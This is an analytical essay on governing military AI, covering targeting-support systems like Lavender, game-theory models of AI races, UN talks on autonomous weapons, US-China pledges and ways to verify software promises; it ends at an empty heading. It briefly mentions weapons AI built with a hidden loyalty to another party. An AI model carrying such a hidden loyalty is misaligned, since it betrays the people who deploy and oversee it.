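Rules written only for autonomous weapons would not cover Lavender, because a person approved its targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose extra scrutiny for any system that meets two conditions. The system must need machine learning to function, which creates risks such as failure in unfamiliar surroundings, and it must contribute to decisions about lethal force, with or without human oversight. This test covers Lavender and Maven but not landmines or older missiles with simple, predictable sensors. It fits the evidence better than a test based on autonomy, but it would not cover an outdated database like the one behind the Minab strike.

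The best-supported of their five recommendations is to develop shared standards for testing these weapons, which a voluntary group of states would keep revising. Each government would test its own systems with its own staff, so it would not have to reveal sensitive details. They prioritize performance in realistic conditions over models that people can interpret. SlimmeCheck supports that priority, since its designers could inspect its reasoning but still needed a live trial to discover that the bias had returned.

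The rules would also ban AI from making nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, and either ban or tightly restrict its advice on nuclear strategy. The case for these limits rests on how terrible a single failure would be, since there is no record of such failures to study. Most nuclear powers would give up little by accepting the ban on launch decisions, because they already promise human control. A ban on advice would be hard to enforce.

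The third proposal is to ban "AI generals", meaning systems that give orders to human soldiers. Language models have given inconsistent answers in wargames, but this is only indirect evidence for caution. An army could also evade the ban by having an officer read out the machine's orders, so the ban would need the same requirements for review times and logs as targeting.

The last two proposals concern civilian AI. One is to clarify when a data center, model or even a researcher contributing to military work becomes a lawful target, a question no state can settle alone. The other is for universities and companies to publish their own rules for separating civilian research from military work, and to disclose military funding. Doing so might protect researchers' independence, but the evidence on wrongful deaths and repression has little bearing on this proposal.

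### What would these rules cost an army?

The drawback is greatest for a small country under attack. If it has only two trained analysts, a 30-minute rule limits it to 32 reviewed targets a day, and some of the launchers it doesn't get to may fire on its cities. A government can reduce this problem by requiring the full review only for people and buildings, since bombing the wrong house can kill a family, while a tank in an empty field rarely needs half an hour of study. Waivers could cover emergencies, but they should expire after a few weeks unless the legislature renews them.

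Testing also takes time, and a full field trial of every software update could leave troops with obsolete drones. A short automated test for small changes, with a full trial every few months, would be a reasonable compromise. Until a new version has had its full trial, troops should use it only against military equipment far from civilians.

Strict rules could endanger civilians if they delayed software that protects them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a program that searches the area around a proposed target for sites on the No Strike List, a US list of protected civilian facilities, and on any other list the commander chooses. The program cannot add targets, so it should get quicker approval than Lavender would. Inspectors should still check the lists, because the program cannot flag a school that is missing from them.

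## Why do states race, and can knowledge of the risks slow them?

A government that makes its analysts spend 30 minutes on each target has to consider that a rival may not. If both fear falling behind, both may drop precautions they would have preferred to keep. Research on the dangers can slow such a race, but only if a failure would hurt the state that hurried and each state has some reason to believe the other will slow down too.

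### The security dilemma

No world government protects states from one another, so they arm themselves. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains that much of what a state does to become safer makes other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but the same ships could seize German colonies and cut off German trade. Such conflicts are not always misunderstandings. Jervis adds that Germany built its fleet as a weapon against Britain.

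A British army memo from 1903, which Jervis quotes, illustrates this reasoning. Britain and Russia were both considering railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain an advantage. If both did, Britain would have wasted its money but be no less secure. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. The memo therefore favored building, and it never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build.

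Hegseth reasoned similarly in his January 2026 memorandum on AI for the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and told officials to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not do what people intend. The public text gives no estimate of either risk. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. On its face, this power could cover much of Directive 3000.09.

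Jervis compares two games to explain when states can avoid such a race. In the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, so he leaves only if he doubts that the others will stay. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Hunters therefore need to trust one another, while prisoners also need different incentives or the prospect of repeated play.

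### A race between two equal states

Suppose two equally capable states are each developing AI to run much of their armed forces, and each can work carefully or hastily. Careful development avoids disaster with probability 0.9, and hasty development with probability 0.6. If both work at the same speed, they are equally likely to finish first. If only one is hasty, it finishes first. Finishing first without a disaster is worth 1 to a state, and any other outcome is worth 0.

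If both states are careful, each can expect 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A state that rushes against a careful rival is sure to finish first and can expect 0.6. If the rival rushes, a careful state can expect nothing, while a state that also rushes can expect 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Rushing is the better choice in either case, so the states face a prisoner's dilemma in which both rush and each can expect 0.3 instead of 0.45.

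Now suppose new research shows that hasty development avoids disaster only 30 percent of the time.

| | Both careful | One hasty, one careful | Both hasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haste is safe 60% of the time | 0.45 each | 0.60 for the hasty state, 0 for the careful one | 0.30 each |
| Haste is safe 30% of the time | 0.45 each | 0.30 for the hasty state, 0 for the careful one | 0.15 each |

Mutual care is now stable, because a state that rushed against a careful rival would get 0.3 instead of 0.45. But mutual haste is stable too, because a state that slowed down while its rival kept rushing would get 0 instead of 0.15. The research has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and each state still needs assurance that the other will be careful.

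Care is the better choice for a state only if it thinks the probability p that its rival will be careful is above 0.5. Care gives it 0.45p, and haste gives it 0.3p + 0.15(1 − p). If haste were safe only 10 percent of the time, p would need to be only about 0.13. The more dangerous two rivals believe haste to be, the less they need to trust each other. A small increase in the estimated danger may change nothing, though. If the research had lowered the estimated chance that haste is safe from 0.6 to 0.5, rushing alone would still have beaten mutual care, and both states would have kept racing.

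The game treats a disaster as no worse than losing. If a disaster counted as −1 instead of 0, mutual care would be stable even with the original 60 percent estimate, since each state would get 0.35 from mutual care and 0.2 from rushing alone. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) explores this possibility for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all economically relevant work. In its model, two states choose whether to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the states think a catastrophe would do relatively little harm, both race. If they think it would do more harm, each pauses if it trusts the other to do so, and if they think the harm would be greater still, each pauses whatever the other does. When one state has a clear lead, it may pause for safety while the other races to overtake it.

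Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving toward restraint because people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as dangerous. Their evidence is mostly expert statements and opinion polls, such as a 2023 survey in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. This is weak evidence about government decision-makers. Hegseth, for example, wrote his memorandum after most of these warnings. Two members of Roussel's team also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

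### Who would the bad news stop?

A direct test gave little support to the idea that higher risk makes competitors more careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 172 pairs of people played a race lasting at least five rounds. Each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them a step and a half and paid more. Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

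Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60 percent. Their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. They were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and players who were behind tended to take more risks than those ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns still need to be confirmed in a new experiment. The players were also not government ministers, and they could lose only their winnings. Still, a setback could hurt only the player who had taken the risk, which should have made caution easier to encourage than in a real race, where other people bear part of the harm.

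A government may also accept that haste is dangerous for others but think itself an exception. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of the race to human-level AI, includes developers who justify going faster with the belief that they are better at safety than their rivals. In the game above, a state that read the 30 percent estimate but thought its own engineers could achieve 60 percent would still rush. Tests of its own systems might persuade it to slow down when a general study would not.

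The game assumes that a disaster ruins the winner's prize. That assumption is reasonable for an accidental nuclear war, or for an army whose AI turns out to be loyal to someone else. Armies also have reason to fix weapons that hit their own side. In 2003, American Patriot missiles shot down a British and a US jet, killing three airmen. But a weapon that hits the wrong target often hurts other people more than its owner. The missile that hit the school in Minab killed Iranian children and did no physical damage to the United States.

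Suppose a failure takes away only a fifth of the winner's prize because the victims live elsewhere. Even if rushing is safe just 30 percent of the time, a state that rushes against a careful rival can expect 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 of the prize, while mutual care gives each state 0.49. The states are back in a prisoner's dilemma, even though both know exactly how dangerous the weapon is. More research on error rates won't help unless somebody penalizes the owner for the errors, through compensation, prosecutions or the loss of allies, and that depends on outsiders finding out what happened.

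The model fits AI-enabled political control even less well. The main opponent of a police force that scans protesters is the country's own population, and Moscow's police lose nothing if Beijing's have better cameras. A civil-rights lawyer would read Beraja and colleagues' evidence that face recognition reduces unrest in China as a warning, but an interior minister who wants fewer protests, in any kind of government, could see it as a reason to adopt the technology. Such a minister has more reason to worry about research showing that surveillance hides public anger from the government, or that a supplier could build a hidden loyalty into armed robots.

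### Is it safer to know how strong a rival is?

States also collect information about each other's progress, which can make a race more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, defined as capability minus s, finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

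A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, so the cut raises its expected payoff by εse/μ. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), with s capped at 1. Teams are therefore more careful when skill matters more, when they dislike each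 other less and when there are fewer of them.

Putting numbers into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with a maximum capability of 2, gives these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

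Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's. A team that learns it is weak will probably lose anyway, so it has little to lose by taking more risk. When every team knows every team's capability, the danger comes from close races. With enmity at 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team, so a leader that is ahead by only 0.3 accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. But knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and capability matters little.

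None of this is a reason to suppress research on the dangers, because the teams in the model already know exactly how likely a disaster is at each level of safety. They learn only about each other's strength.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) drops the assumption that the state with the highest score always wins. It adds a measure of "decisiveness", m, which determines how much a small lead matters. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins about 52 percent of the time when m is 1 and 99 percent of the time when m is 50. When m is low, states therefore have little reason to cut corners on safety to gain a small lead.

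This changes the result about information. When m is high, it is more dangerous for both states to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, as Armstrong and colleagues found for bitter rivals. When m is low, openness is safer because a laggard that can see it is far behind has less reason to gamble, and two close rivals have less to gain from a last sprint. In one example with strong enmity, the switch happens at m = 6. This is hard to apply to actual armies because nobody can measure m for military AI, as Emery-Xu and colleagues concede for technology races in general.

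Another extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues fits military AI better than the basic model does. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner can cause a disaster, but two rival armies would both test and deploy their weapons. When the loser can also cause a disaster, each state gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so both take less care. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that a democracy takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, though this follows from an assumption that democracies mind disasters more.

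The paper illustrates the model with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of long-range missiles, hoping the United States would give up. The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country rushed to build more missiles. By 1961, when the Americans discovered the mistake, they had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Sputnik, an open demonstration by a close rival in 1957, pushed the United States to launch a satellite within four months. South Africa built its nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race.

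These examples show that the model's mechanisms are plausible, but they do not test the model, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations. The missile case also suggests that accurate information has a limited effect, since the United States built most of the more than 1,000 missiles it had by 1965 after learning that it was ahead.

If openness reveals a large gap, the leader might offer the laggard benefits in return for not racing. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Many countries accepted a similar bargain when they renounced nuclear weapons and received help with nuclear power. The bargain would be harder for AI because its civilian and military uses are so close that the shared discoveries might improve weapons.

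### Is it an arms race?

Hegseth's memorandum and many critics of military AI refer to "the AI arms race". The defense analyst Paul Scharre rejects the term in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which two rivals of similar strength increase their military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation, and arms race growth at more than 10 percent and sometimes as much as 25 percent. One estimate put US defense spending on AI at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget.

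By this test, AI could hardly cause an arms race even if spending on it rose sharply, because doubling a 0.7 percent share in one year would raise the whole budget by only 0.7 percent. The 0.7 percent figure is old, but Scharre held the same view in a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He put AI at roughly 1 percent of the budget and described an "adoption competition" between the United States and China. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, reports that investment in military and dual-use AI is accelerating worldwide. That points toward an arms race, but faster spending on AI alone does not meet Wallace's definition.

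Spending is a poor measure of the danger, however. Software that lets a drone attack without approval may cost very little, and skipping a test saves an army money. Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the situation better, but he warns that rivals could still enter a "race to the bottom" on safety. They might also automate more of their operations to keep up with each other until people can no longer control the pace of a war.

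Militaries also cut corners for reasons other than foreign rivalry. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to keep to the schedule, the program carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The program manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline, a kind of pressure that even a perfect agreement with China would not remove.

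*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that "race" is the wrong word because military AI keeps improving without a finish line. A lead in AI also tends not to last, because rivals can copy ideas, hire researchers or learn from a published model. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar one four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that some leads in other technologies, such as stealth aircraft, have lasted for decades, but these depended on factories and manufacturing experience, which are harder to copy.

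If they are right, the two-state game is too pessimistic. It has one winner and ends after one round, whereas states that expect to compete for decades can punish a rival that breaks a promise and reward one that keeps it. Jervis notes that cooperation becomes possible when a prisoner's dilemma repeats indefinitely. But even a short lead could matter if a war broke out while it lasted, so knowing that leads are temporary would do little to reassure a general who expects war within a year.

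Arbel and Tokson also warn that talk of a race can create one. If American officials say they must dominate AI, Chinese officials have reason to speed up, and American officials can then cite China's investments as proof of a race. Arbel and Tokson do not measure how much this talk affects either government, and its effect would be hard to separate from that of the weapons themselves. But their warning is consistent with the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, in which players responded more clearly to their opponents' actions than to the size of the risk.

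### When one state stops first

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He extended the ban to toxins in February 1970, and the United States destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years while continuing to research defenses, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*.

The restraint spread, at least on paper. Britain, which had already ended its own program, proposed a treaty against biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed it at first, but changed its position in 1971 and negotiated the final text with the United States, as CISSM's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* recounts. The treaty bans countries from developing, making or keeping such weapons.

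The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but secretly continued its program on a huge scale. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 of the state's own citizens, yet the program went on for more than a decade. After a leading scientist defected to Britain in 1989 and began revealing details, Soviet leaders debated how to keep covering it up, according to documents in the National Security Archive's *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010).

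The United States may have undermined its own example. In the late 1960s it began a deception campaign that falsely implied it had a secret biological weapons program. Some of the false information reportedly reached Moscow through a Soviet general working for the Americans. Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call the campaign "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the American program had never ended. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), they also argue that the Soviet Union appears to have increased its production of an anthrax weapon because it wrongly believed the United States was doing the same.

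In terms of the stag hunt, the Americans had cooperated while persuading the Soviets otherwise. But nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have stopped if it had believed Nixon. Its program was already decades old, and because the treaty provided no inspections, the Soviets could cheat with little fear of getting caught.

The United States could risk being cheated because it still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Its fear of being exploited, which Jervis considers the strongest force behind the security dilemma, was fairly small. The case is therefore good evidence that a powerful state can give up a weapon by itself without disaster, but it does little to show that rivals will follow.

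Some limits on military AI would likewise sacrifice little military advantage. A nuclear power could refuse to let AI launch its missiles even if its rival did not, since the missiles would deter an attack either way. Slowing down target selection during a war could cause an army to lose battles, so a government is less likely to do that alone. It would also struggle to prove that it had done so. Whether a drone waits for an operator's approval can depend on a software setting, which satellites can't photograph as they can a missile silo. A rival that has been lied to before may assume that the drones attack without approval.

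## What limits on military AI have states agreed?

No treaty specifically limits military AI. On November 21, 2026, the 128 members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years drafting an "instrument" on autonomous weapons, but postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding. The United States and China have separately endorsed human control over some uses of AI, mostly in brief statements that neither can check.

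### What the experts agreed in September

The draft will build on three years of work by a group of government experts, whose mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as quoted in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, summarized the report at a preparatory meeting a week later, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial automatic transcript.

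The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and confirms that humanitarian law applies to such weapons. It requires human judgment and control, and lists measures for reducing risks and holding people accountable. Italy's delegate noted that people may exercise this control "directly or indirectly". That seems to allow a commander to set limits in advance and never see the individual target.

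Earlier drafts required humans to review targets selected by AI, but American and Russian diplomats had this requirement removed on the last day of talks, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarizes a Washington Post investigation. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a summary for China's state news agency, says they also removed requirements for weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable". The two countries each sent about ten lawyers to a closed session, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

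Chinese state media have an interest in embarrassing Washington, but other delegates described similar changes at the preparatory meeting. Brazil's delegate complained that the final text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability (the ability to reconstruct why a weapon attacked), which had been in every previous version. Austria's delegate blamed "a few delegations" for last-minute changes.

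Tan notes that several of the deleted provisions resemble ones in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The United States may have been unwilling to commit to other countries that it would follow rules it wanted to remain free to change at home.

Even the stricter draft would not have covered Lavender and Maven, because the talks are limited to autonomous weapons and these are decision-support systems. SIPRI (2025) warned that states might be missing a chance to align the talks with broader discussions of military AI.

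### Five days in Geneva

The November conference had to decide what to do with the experts' report. On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Most states wanted to negotiate a protocol, an addition to the convention that would bind the states that joined it.

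In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the proposal became weaker. Løvold supports a treaty, but his account is unusually detailed. Early in the week, a majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, the "protocol" had become an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was for states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

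The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". He considers the outcome a significant step forward. It goes slightly further than the old mandate because the experts must now draft an instrument, not just its elements. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they will work through 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide on the instrument's legal form only when the drafting ends. Any member can block a binding version at that point too.

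### Who wanted what?

Russia told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should choose its own form of human control.

The United States also prefers voluntary rules, but diplomats described it as looking for a compromise and Russia as filibustering, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report. In September the US delegate had asked for several more years of work, with more meetings and subgroups on legal and technical questions. Some of these are hard, such as when a software update should trigger a new legal review. But Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on earlier weapons treaties, said states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months and dismissed an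 American proposal to take five years.

China's position is less clear. In September its delegate supported the "continuous development of rules" and a mandate acceptable to everyone. Bot Mutiny reports that in November China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. A protocol might restrict China little if it adopted China's narrow definition of an unacceptable weapon.

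The European states disagreed with one another. Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among seven countries that wanted a binding treaty within a year. Switzerland also wanted binding rules but would accept a mixture of binding and non-binding ones. France said in September that it could support negotiating an instrument, while Britain asked only for a mandate with broad support.

Bot Mutiny's summary lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that resisted binding law, but also reports that European states were open to a protocol. According to Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, France and Germany had joined 40 other states in 2025 in declaring the draft elements ready for negotiation, while Britain had not. France and Germany may have wanted negotiations without committing to a binding result.

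Peru's ambassador chaired the committee that handled autonomous weapons. Peru wanted specific rules on which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate. But it was flexible about the mandate, asking for one bold enough to make progress and balanced enough to win broad support.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has no vote, argues in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of these weapons will probably not know whom or what they will hit, or when and where. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that in August the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General repeated their 2023 joint appeal for rules by 2026. After the conference, the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

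### How one state can stop 127 others

A protocol would bind only the states that joined it, so Russia could have let the others negotiate one and then stayed out. The consensus rule also allowed it to block negotiations before they started. A government might block them to avoid the pressure and stigma that a treaty can create even for countries that reject it.

The rule also keeps the countries with the most advanced weapons in the talks, since they know that nobody can outvote them. Singapore's delegate argued in September that a treaty without those countries would hardly be effective. But the rule also lets the least willing country decide how weak the text has to be.

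The UN General Assembly decides by vote, and no country has a veto there. In October 2026, 163 countries backed a resolution on autonomous weapons. Such resolutions do not bind states, but the Assembly can use one to start treaty negotiations. According to *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned*, the UN Secretary-General has recommended that the Assembly take up the issue alongside the Geneva talks because it is the most inclusive body.

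The UN General Assembly has previously adopted a treaty after negotiators failed to reach consensus on it. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. A few days later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020.

Other treaties show the limits of going ahead without the major powers. No nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which the Assembly also launched by vote. As CIVICUS's *Killer robots* explains, governments agreed the 1997 ban on antipersonnel mines outside the Geneva convention, which only restricts such mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left it, partly because Russia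 was free to use mines against them.

The 163 countries would not necessarily all support a treaty negotiated through the Assembly, since voting for a resolution commits them to little. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. Some of them oppose changing forums. South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate but warned against moving the talks out of the convention, because parallel talks could deepen divisions.

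### Why was it easier to ban blinding lasers?

In October 1995 the same convention, under the same consensus rule, produced a ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently.

Sweden and Switzerland had raised the issue of blinding lasers in 1986. Between 1989 and 1991 the Red Cross brought together military specialists, lawyers, eye doctors and psychiatrists. These experts found that a portable laser could burn a soldier's retina from a great distance in a fraction of a second, that doctors could not repair the damage, and that sudden blindness was often more disabling than other war injuries. Their findings supported a legal argument that the weapons caused more suffering than any military purpose required.

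The medical evidence alone did not persuade the United States, which was developing laser weapons and opposed a ban until 1995, when campaigners and members of Congress put pressure on the Pentagon. By then China was offering a blinding laser for sale, so American soldiers and pilots could expect to face such weapons. States agreed on the ban before any army had used blinding lasers widely.

The ban on blinding lasers barely limited what armies could do, since they could still shoot enemy soldiers instead of blinding them. It applies only to lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so soldiers can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes blind people by accident.

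Autonomous weapons are harder to restrict than blinding lasers. A blinding laser causes a distinctive injury, but a drone's explosive causes the same wounds whether a person or software chose the target. Critics object to how autonomous weapons select their victims, and the evidence for that objection depends on the software, the place and the orders. Autonomy is also useful in many kinds of weapons, and armies already use it in combat.

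A narrow ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be the closest equivalent to the ban on blinding lasers. The Red Cross supports one, but Article 36 notes that the 2025 draft elements did not include it. Even this narrow ban would require armies to give up more than the laser ban did, since drones that can find infantry despite jamming are valuable in Ukraine.

### What have the United States and China promised?

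In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement was not a treaty and did not define "control". Like other nuclear powers' promises, it does not cover advice from AI.

The later record is less clear. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) compares the two sides' accounts. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) reports a further claim by US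 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

| When | What the countries reportedly agreed | Where the claim comes from |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written accounts by both governments |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | US announcement |
| November 2026 | AI should be "always under human control" | China's account |
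| November 2026 | Some "joint guardrails" are necessary | Trump's remarks, without details |
| November 2026 | Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remarks, but no written statement |

If Bessent's version were a firm commitment, it could require a major change in American policy, because the Pentagon's directive does not require a person to approve each target. But "involved" could also mean only that a commander switched the weapon on. Without a written text, neither country can hold the other to the stricter reading.

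The Shenzhen talks took place the same week as the Geneva conference. Bot Mutiny reports that the US delegation mentioned the leaders' discussion of human control over autonomous weapons but remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

A channel for reporting incidents could be more useful than another general promise, if both sides answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defense chiefs, and China declined. The two countries would also need to agree on what to report. A drone that crosses a border because its navigation failed is an obvious example, but both militaries may be reluctant to admit that their software mistook a ship for a target.

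Many states have not joined the broader voluntary agreements on military AI. More than 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a blueprint for responsible military AI at a 2024 summit in Seoul, but China did not, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. At the next summit, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed the final agreement.

### Can anyone check a promise about software?

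Suppose two neighboring states agree that their armed drones will never attack without an operator's approval. An inspector visits an air base, examines a drone and watches an operator press the approval button. That night, an engineer could install an update that removes the need for approval, and no one could detect the change from the drone's appearance or from watching its next attack.

Older arms agreements dealt with objects that inspectors could count. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched. Inspectors cannot count software this way, because an army can copy it in seconds and hide it anywhere. If a state gave inspectors a drone's full code, they would learn how to jam or deceive the drone, and they still could not be sure that every other drone ran the same version.

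States can exchange evidence about how they test and use their weapons. This could help each side judge whether the other is being careful, though it would not prove compliance. That judgment matters because a state may race if it expects its rival to.

| What a state could share | What a rival could learn | What it would not prove |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods and results | Whether operators can stop the weapon in realistic conditions | That the deployed version is the one the army tested |
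| Doctrine | Who may approve an attack, and when | That troops follow the rules |
| Invitations to exercises | How units normally supervise their weapons | That they would do the same in a war |
| Logs after an incident | What the weapon detected and who approved the attack | That the weapon recorded everything correctly |
| Incident notices | That a strange maneuver was a malfunction | That the state reports every malfunction |

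Demonstrations are better at revealing common faults than rare ones. Suppose observers watch a drone obey all 30 stop commands it is given. If the command failed once in every ten attempts, the chance of this result would be only about 4 percent (0.9^30). If it failed once in a hundred, the chance would be about 74 percent, so the observers could easily miss the fault.

Logs are more sensitive because they reveal what a weapon can detect. A state could keep them secret but make later tampering detectable. After each mission, it would compute a hash of the log, which is a short code produced by a public function, and give the rival only that code. Changing one character in the log would produce a different code. If a drone sank a fishing boat, a neutral investigator could ask for the log and compare it with the code to check whether anyone had edited it. The state could still refuse to hand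 over the log, or record false data in the first place.

Militaries already notify each other of some activities. During the Cold War, European states agreed to announce large military exercises and invite observers. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range missiles, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. A similar rule could require countries to give notice before testing a large autonomous swarm near a rival's border.

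Some governments suggested modest first steps at the preparatory meeting in September. The United States proposed that states voluntarily share how they apply humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, to build confidence. India wanted a forum where states could discuss how they implement the agreed elements at home. France listed subjects that needed more work, including testing standards, legal reviews of modified weapons, and limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission.

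National rules could supply much of this evidence. The Pentagon's directive already requires realistic tests, and the Senate committee's defense bill would also require records of how weapons choose targets and a repository of incidents. But these measures mainly inform the Pentagon. A statute could also require the Pentagon to publish its doctrine and a summary of its test methods, and to notify another country promptly if an autonomous weapon malfunctioned near that country's forces. China could begin by publishing rules for its own forces. The United States and China could do this without a treaty, though each would be more likely to continue if the other reciprocated.

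### What about surveillance at home?

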